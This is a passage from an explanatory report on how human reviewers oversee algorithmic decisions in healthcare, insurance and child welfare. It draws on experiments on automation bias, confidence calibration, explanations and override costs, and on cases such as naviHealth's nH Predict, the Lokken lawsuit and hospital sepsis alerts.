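The judgement-first order is worth using if the extra wrong outputs that reviewers reject matter more than the extra right ones they reject. Suppose the system is right on a share *p* of cases. Changing to the judgement-first order raises the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject by *g* and the share of right outputs they reject by *l*. If accepting a wrong output is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the change helps when:

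*k*(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

For the veterinary radiologists' clearest findings, *g* was four percentage points and *l* was two. By these figures, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, judging first is better only when the system is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the system is right 94 per cent of the time, judging first is better only if accepting a wrong output is at least about eight times as bad as rejecting a right one. Both thresholds are rough because the estimates of *g* and *l* are so uncertain.

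Judging first makes most sense when the reviewer is more accurate than the system, or has information it lacks, because she then loses little by giving its output too little weight. The joint-ranking model also supports pairing an algorithm with a more accurate person. With three options and a shortlist of two, a person who is right 67 per cent of the time alone can benefit from an independent algorithm that is right only 60 per cent of the time. But if the algorithm is right at least 71 per cent of the time, it does better alone than the two do together, because she has the final say.

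When the system is clearly more accurate and both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, showing the score first is usually better, because reviewers follow more of the good advice. It may still be less accurate than having no reviewer, as it was with the veterinary radiologists. Time pressure strengthens the case for judging first, since participants in the medicine puzzles who saw the score first accepted many more bad recommendations when they were timed.

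How the second step should work also depends on which kind of error does more harm. If missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman, a radiologist could search the whole image first and then use the software's marks only to add findings. If unnecessary treatment is the greater danger, the radiologist should also be free to withdraw a finding when the software gives good reason to doubt it.

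Reviewers may count these costs differently from the people their decisions affect. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) considers mistakes that a person would not have made without an AI, such as a radiologist dismissing a cancer she would otherwise have reported. In the paper's invented example, using the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But the clinic's overall benefit falls to 0.15, mainly because a lawsuit or reprimand may follow when the AI has led a radiologist to miss a cancer.

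Judging before seeing the score would make such mistakes easier to prove, because the radiologist's original answer would be on record. An organisation could use that record to find out when its system misleads people. But a radiologist who knows that colleagues or lawyers may read the record has a reason to keep her first answer, even when she thinks the AI is probably right.

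## What else on the screen changes the reviewer's judgement?

The form of the output, the reasons shown with it and the work it takes to reject it can all affect whether a reviewer catches a mistake. For example, two hospitals could use the same sepsis software and show doctors its output at the same moment. If one shows a red box and the other shows a 61 per cent chance of sepsis, a list of reasons and a button that starts treatment, their doctors could still make different decisions.

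### Flags, colours and probabilities

Many systems calculate a probability and then show the reviewer something simpler, such as a yes-or-no flag or a colour band. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) gives a common reason, which is that clinicians can't easily tell what to do about a 0.28 risk of death. The network therefore added coloured alerts to its probabilities. A patient gets a green alert when the chance of discharge within a day or two passes a threshold, and a red one when the risk of death is high or has risen enough since the day before. A doctor who looked only at the red alert couldn't tell whether the patient had been gravely ill all week or had just got worse.

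A threshold also hides how close a case came to falling on the other side. Suppose software flags a benefit claim when it estimates the chance of fraud at 60 per cent or more, and a clerk sends a claim to investigators if she thinks fraud is more likely than not. One flagged claim has a 61 per cent chance of fraud and another 95 per cent. In each file, the clerk finds an employer's letter that halves the odds of fraud. The chance falls to 44 per cent for the first claim and 90 per cent for the second, so she should send on only the second.

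If the reviewer sees only the flags, she has to treat both claims as typical flagged claims. Suppose those have a 75 per cent chance of fraud on average. The letter lowers her estimate to 60 per cent, so she sends both to the investigators. A claim at 59 per cent has no flag and may never reach her.

Showing the number as well may not be enough. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's percentages, yet the red triangle at 60 per cent still influenced them. People also interpret probabilities differently. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, cites a study in which judges in one New York district attached different probabilities to the same legal standards, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. More detailed risk figures might therefore make judges less consistent. But according to the paper, there is also little evidence that levels such as low,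 medium and high lead to better-informed decisions.

The screen can also show how past cases with each score turned out. In the child-protection experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), the screen gave a risk category for every child in a referral, and a chart showed how often children in each category entered foster care within two years. The screen also emphasised the family's highest category, which is 17 in the paper's example of three children in categories 15, 16 and 17. A family with one child in category 17 and two in category 3 would have the same highest category, so the worker would need to look at the other numbers too.

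### Do explanations expose wrong advice?

An explanation might list the facts that raised a score, highlight words in a document or argue for the answer in a sentence or two. Designers hope reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the output. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers and an AI about as accurate as the workers.

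Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers had written a short argument for each option, so even a wrong answer came with a plausible case.

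People working alone judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89 per cent right, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes there easy to spot.

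Highlighting can mislead people by encouraging them to skip the rest of the text. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees only the opening highlighted may stop reading there. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Highlights chosen by a researcher instead of the AI didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although 70 per cent of people who saw them on the beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

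The problem persists with newer AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each price based on the car's photographs and specifications, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. Divided separately, half saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The table shows the same 240 people divided in each of these ways.

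| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to accept more correct advice. They also rejected slightly less wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Separate verdicts led people to accept more advice, both correct and wrong, but only when the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as proof that the advice was correct, though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

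People who saw neither addition judged 61.8 per cent of the prices correctly, and people who saw both judged 66.9 per cent correctly. Someone who copied every one of the model's verdicts would have scored 75 per cent. The gain from the additions came from people accepting more advice from a model that was usually right, rather than from better judgement. If the model had been right only half the time and people had accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates, the gain would have been less than one percentage point.

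The same explanation can also affect people differently. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a wrong AI suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those with experience. When it came with a bar chart, the experienced group switched 59 per cent of the time. An organisation that tests its explanations only on its software developers could therefore choose one that misleads its clerks.

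Some explanations do help people notice mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and people were more likely to question its decision if a visual explanation contradicted a written one. The car buyers did not react to conflicting verdicts this way, possibly because they didn't know what the conflict implied about the overall answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a chatbot study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could increase reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Sources let readers check an answer instead of relying on how well it is argued, since a wrong answer can be argued as well as a right one.

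Hiding the AI's recommendation does not guarantee better judgement either. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, replacing the AI's prediction with evidence on all three price levels cut people's agreement with its wrong predictions from 74 to 53 per cent. Another group saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction, without being told which price level it supported. They agreed with 54 per cent of the wrong predictions but disagreed with 41 per cent of the right ones, compared with 24 per cent for people who saw evidence on every level. In a follow-up, participants' comments suggested that they often ignored evidence they could not connect to an answer.

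Full evidence can still mislead. For one house in the follow-up, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

### What a confidence figure can do

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80 per cent of the outputs with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI's raw confidence in its judgements of reviews was poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks, and corrected it before displaying it. Their finding that confidence alone worked as well as explanations may not apply to systems that show uncorrected confidence.

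Even perfectly calibrated confidence figures may not help a reviewer find mistakes. For example, a system that is right on 70 of 100 cases would be perfectly calibrated if it showed 70 per cent confidence on every one. If it correctly showed 90 per cent on half of the cases and 50 per cent on the other half, 25 of the 30 mistakes would be in the second half, and she would know which half to check more closely. The confidence figures for the beer and book reviews were useful in this way. Of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of 50, seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence.

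Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. They asked 126 people to guess which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants then saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence and could change their answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in all three groups of 42, but each group saw a different level of confidence.

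| Average confidence shown | AI's advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's displayed confidence was too high, people followed wrong advice 41 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent. When it was too low, they rejected more good advice. Either error cut the benefit of having the AI by more than a third. Only 26 per cent of the people who saw the inflated figures realised they were too high.

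In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, instead of simply discounting the figures. Correcting the figures would probably have helped more than warning people about them.

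Wording can influence a reviewer much as a confidence figure does. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Such wording helps people find mistakes only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Some organisations may tell reviewers the system's overall error rate. This doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, and it becomes misleading if the cases change. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, told their online workers an accuracy figure well above what the AI achieved in the main test.

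### Facts the system never had

If the system never received a fact, its explanation or confidence figure can't supply it, so a reviewer can find it only by looking beyond the screen.

The nurse Adam Hart described such a case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A Nevada hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor instead gave her a drug to raise her blood pressure. The hospital declined to comment, so this is Hart's account alone.

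In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, tried a device that had problems with both its display and its data. The BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, continuously tracked the heart rate, temperature and breathing of patients in the bone marrow transplant unit, and alerted nurses to changes. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were "vague", because they reported changes in vital signs without specifics. Nurses had to work out what had changed before they could decide whether it mattered.

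Clearer alerts would have solved only part of the problem. Beebe said managers had told nurses that the BioButton could help detect strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for patients on the unit. Early signs can include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, but the device measured none of these. She said changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing would appear late.

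The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital was finding that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health says it piloted the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors. Both accounts suggest that the alerts added little to what staff already knew, but neither includes figures on how many problems the nurses or the device caught first.

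A hospital can check whether its reviewers know something useful that a score leaves out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) does this with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which helps doctors decide whether a patient with bleeding in the gut needs hospital care. The method groups patients who have the same score and compares those the doctors admitted with those they sent home. If the admitted patients have serious problems more often, the doctors must have used information that the score lacks. If there is no difference, the doctors' decisions add nothing that this test can detect, and giving them more time with the same screen is unlikely to help.

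### When disagreeing takes more work

A reviewer who notices a mistake may still let it pass if correcting it is much more work than accepting it. Software often fills in the system's answer, so agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing may mean finding the right answer, typing it and explaining it to a manager. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 120 cases, or 30 seconds each. If every override takes two extra minutes of form-filling, ten overrides take 20 minutes and leave her 20 seconds to read each case.

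Bulk approval makes the difference larger, because any case that nobody picks out gets the system's answer. When Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, someone would have had to pick out a denial before rejecting it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how a small amount of extra work affects reviewers' judgement. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. On each screen, participants saw a table and a suggested value, and judged whether the value was correct. Half of them also had to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect.

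Everyone checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. The results come from the other seven, four of which were wrong. People who had to type the correct value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect and accepted more of the wrong ones.

However, they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. One possible reason is that people who had to look for a better value sometimes discovered that the suggested one was correct. The difference in accuracy disappeared in an analysis that allowed for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (2026), reports the extra errors that people accepted but not the extra correct values they kept.

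The extra typing therefore made people more likely to accept any suggestion, good or bad, much as the separate verdicts did in the car-price experiment. In a workplace where nearly all outputs are right, this could raise overall accuracy but also lead reviewers to accept more of the rare errors.

The other changes to the task had little effect. People who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than people who began with three right ones. Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win.

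The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to spot, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent roughly 55 seconds on a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

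Participants' attitudes to AI and automation also predicted how well they did. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week before the task, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

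No group in the experiment worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors people missed they would also have made on their own. The task was also short, and Beck and colleagues note that having to type corrections might discourage people more over a full working day.

They suggest dividing the work, so that one person judges whether each value is right and another corrects the ones marked wrong. The first person would have no reason to accept a doubtful value just to avoid typing. She would probably also reject more values that were right, as participants did when they didn't have to type a correction, and the second person would spend time checking those. The second person would also need to work from the original table. Beck and colleagues warn that when several people see the same suggested answer, they may agree with one another because it has influenced all of them.

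## Do reviewers believe they may overrule the system?

A reviewer who finds a mistake and has time to correct it may still leave it alone because she expects to get in trouble for overriding the system. Her perceived authority is lower than her formal authority. For example, nurses may treat every alert as an order even when their hospital has told them they can dismiss any alert.

### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

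*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the BioButton's alerts vague, also disagreed with a sepsis alert. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. She would have needed a doctor's approval to depart from it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test found no sepsis.

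UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that a nurse who disagreed with an alert should use her judgement and contact the doctor. It said nurses would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe, as a union representative, has a stake in how much say nurses get over new technology, and the hospital has a stake in defending its rules. Both accounts could be sincere, because a nurse who hears "contact the doctor" as "ask for permission" believes she has less authority than her managers think they gave her.

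Other nurses have reported similar limits. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The nurses' beliefs may differ from their employers' written rules, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

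Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who noticed a dialysis catheter, had good evidence for overriding the sepsis alert, but he could act on it only by disobeying an instruction. According to Scientific American, he objected to giving the patient intravenous fluids, but the charge nurse, who was directing the work, told him to do it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and the argument grew until a doctor overheard it and stepped in. The hospital said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

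### What the reviewer stands to lose

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer might follow a system she thinks is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything she knows about the case. If she agrees with a wrong output, she is blamed by an amount *A*. If she overrides a right one, she is blamed by an amount *B*. Her expected blame is *qA* for agreeing and (1 − *q*)*B* for overriding, so overriding is better for her only when:

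*q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose a reviewer wants to minimise the blame she can expect. If she would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the system and for wrongly accepting its output, she should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If the blame for wrongly overriding is nine times as large, she should override only when she is more than 90 per cent sure the output is wrong.

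This can greatly reduce the number of errors a reviewer catches. In the earlier model of rare errors, she forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. The table shows the results of the blame calculation for that model when 10 per cent of outputs are wrong.

| Blame for overriding wrongly, compared with agreeing wrongly | How sure she must be | Wrong outputs she catches | Right outputs she overrides |
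|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 67% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| Three times | 75% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Nine times | 90% | 12% | 0.07% |

More time or a better screen would help her only if it made her much more certain.

Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. A wrong denial that nobody appeals causes the reviewer no trouble, while a manager may question every payment she approves against the system's advice. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If only 5 per cent of wrong agreements were discovered, but all wrong overrides were, and both drew equal blame, a reviewer trying to avoid blame would have to be about 95 per cent sure the system was wrong before overriding it.

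Some overrides cost the reviewer something even when she is right, because she has to argue with a supervisor or falls short of a target. If this cost is *C*, she should override only when:

*q* > (*B* + *C*)/(*A* + *B*)

Once *C* is as large as *A*, the right-hand side is at least 1, so overriding is not worthwhile for the reviewer even when they are certain the system is wrong. A conscientious reviewer may still override for the patient's sake, but an organisation that relies on this is asking its staff to act against their own interests.

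### The 1 per cent target at naviHealth

The best-documented example of such a consequence comes from naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the company in a four-part series for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

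The company's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar people in a database of six million patients and produces the estimate and a target discharge date. The case manager gathers the medical records and either asks for more care or recommends that payment stop. One of naviHealth's doctors makes the final decision.

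The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. In 2019, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth doctor cited the prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

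Several former employees told STAT that the software had helped them understand what patients were likely to need. They objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth took over. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. The company added up the days across all of a case manager's patients, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

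One long extension could use up this margin for months. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, described a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. To keep those 16 extra days within 1 per cent, a case manager would need about 1,600 predicted days, or roughly 100 patients with predicted stays of 16 days each, unless some patients left earlier than predicted. The extra days counted against the case manager even when the patient needed them, so they are an example of the cost *C*.

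Former case managers said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. She recalled that when a 78-year-old man could not yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay for him, so the case is better evidence of pressure on her than of a wrong decision.

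Case managers also had to defend the prediction to other people. A training document included a reply for them to use if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say that the software had compared the patient with similar people around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question would be a fair one to ask a nursing home, which may profit from keeping a patient longer than necessary. But the case managers had less reason to welcome a convincing answer if acting on it hurt their own figures.

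Even those who asked for more care often didn't get it. In 2021 employees complained internally that a doctor was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents. If the supervisor was right, the case manager was the last person to consider the patient's situation closely, and the doctor made the decision without knowing her judgement.

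Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, which might have given staff a reason to avoid wrong denials. Lynch said her supervisor tracked her appeals and told her she had too many. But the supervisor asked why patients were appealing and whether Lynch had explained things well enough, not whether the denials were right. A case manager could reduce her appeals by making better recommendations or by talking patients out of appealing.

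UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the company considers many factors when it assesses employees. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes naviHealth as saying that its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", and reports that the doctors who make the final decisions work for the insurer and usually don't examine patients.

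The company described the tool as a guide, which is compatible with the employees' accounts. Case managers had formal authority to ask for more days, and doctors had formal authority to grant them, but the employees described feeling that they had little authority. The November article on the target drew on interviews with only three former employees, two of them anonymous, and people who left unhappily may not be typical. But the target appears in internal documents, and the company did not deny that it existed.

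A later change at naviHealth suggests that giving reviewers more formal authority may not be enough. Until November 2023, staff had to send certain requests for rehabilitation straight to a doctor, including most requests from permanent nursing-home residents. Managers then told staff they could use more discretion. According to one employee, who refused to comply, managers also asked staff to log each approval for a nursing-home resident in a spreadsheet. The spokesperson said she knew of no such instruction. If staff have to log approvals but not refusals, they can infer that they may have to explain an approval.

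### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 families of former patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

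The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the complaint. It alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If so, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be much lower than 90 per cent. It could also be high, and the staff who approved the denials would not learn of most of their mistakes because so few patients appeal.

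In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used AI instead. Like the Cigna case, the lawsuit therefore depends partly on whether a doctor's formal decision is enough if the doctor follows the software.

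The most relevant evidence may come from UnitedHealth's personnel files, which could show whether managers punished employees for extending stays. Interviews with former employees can't settle that question. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the company to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company must also hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code.

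The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong or that fear of managers caused them, since the company could have changed its policies at the same time.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group denied most of them in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and noted that the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set an approximate trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may change, because on 1 September the court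 extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### Sepsis alerts by telephone at Duke

Duke University Hospital uses a system called Sepsis Watch to estimate the risk of sepsis for every patient in the emergency department. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the results on a tablet from elsewhere in the building. When the system puts a patient at high risk or finds that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the doctor in charge. Treatment starts only if the doctor agrees. Because the alert leads to a conversation, the nurse and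 the doctor can each disagree with it without breaking a protocol.

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. Doctors said they were more likely to ignore automatic pop-up alerts than a call from a nurse, although the calls interrupted their work. The nurses learned to make the calls welcome by grouping several patients into one call, avoiding shift changes and mentioning something from the chart to show that they had read it.

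Doctors felt free to dismiss alerts on clinical grounds, but some feared a malpractice claim if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. One nurse recalled that, early on, doctors asked whether the calls were connected with lawsuits. A phone call from a named colleague makes it easier to prove that someone warned the doctor, which raises *B*, the blame for overriding wrongly. Nurses said that working together became easier over time.

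The nurses could question the software, but many were reluctant to question the doctors. One said that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, she didn't argue, because the doctor had seen the patient while she was looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to press a doctor she had no working relationship with. Deferring is sensible when the doctor has examined the patient and the nurse has not, but it means that a busy doctor's quick "no" will usually go unchallenged.

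The interviews can't show whether the arrangement led to better decisions than the one at UC Davis, because Sandhu did not measure how often doctors dismissed alerts or what happened to those patients. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the program, and several of the paper's authors are named inventors of the model. Still, the hospital used the interviews to change its procedure so that nurses no longer had to call when a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment.

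### Child-welfare workers who disagreed with the score

Allegheny County's hotline workers, who often resisted the false scores during the software fault, also had mixed feelings about their authority. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline workers and supervisors and watched them use the risk score. Workers said they knew things about families that the score left out, such as why a particular person had called. They also knew that the score predicted events over the next two years, while their job was to judge whether a child needed help now.

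The score was officially advisory, but workers told the researchers that they felt pressure not to disagree with it too often. The "mandatory screen-in" label, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval, added to that pressure. Workers had been told little about how the model worked, so they were often unsure how to explain to a supervisor why it was wrong in a particular case.

Workers at the child welfare hotline still often disagreed with the score. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of the hotline's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they had looked at each family's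 whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that each override was right, and the effect on accuracy was less clear. But the study shows that pressure to agree doesn't always turn review into rubber-stamping. Unlike naviHealth's case managers, the hotline workers had a large *A* as well as a large *B*, because agreeing with a low score could leave a child in danger, and a worker could expect severe blame if that child was later hurt.

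### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

The Duke doctors' fear of lawsuits has some support in experiments with potential jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, people showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. A doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would therefore have a clearer reason to accept a recommendation of standard care than to reject one of unusual care.

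In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), people read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The scan and the mistake were the same in every version of the case. When no AI was involved, 56 per cent of people sided with the patient. The share was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had rejected the flag.

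A radiologist who knew these results would find it safer to accept flags. If she wrongly rejects one, jurors may blame her more than if she had never used the software, whereas wrongly accepting one usually leads to another scan or an unnecessary consultation, which is less likely to result in a lawsuit. Some extra caution is good for patients, because missing a bleed is much worse than ordering another scan. But her fear of blame doesn't weaken when the software gives so many false flags that the extra tests do more harm than good.

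In another version of the brain-bleed case, participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false, and the share siding with the patient fell from 73 to 49 per cent. Participants in all of these experiments judged short written cases alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a rejected warning than of how often doctors would lose in court.

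### Making reviewers answer for their accuracy

Blame can also make reviewers more careful, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students in a simulated cockpit like the one described earlier. Students who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid. They had a reason to check the gauges, because the researchers would judge whether they had responded correctly.

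Telling people that they are accountable doesn't always make them feel accountable. In a 1998 study of automation bias in professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made little difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that an organisation could produce the same feeling in everyone.

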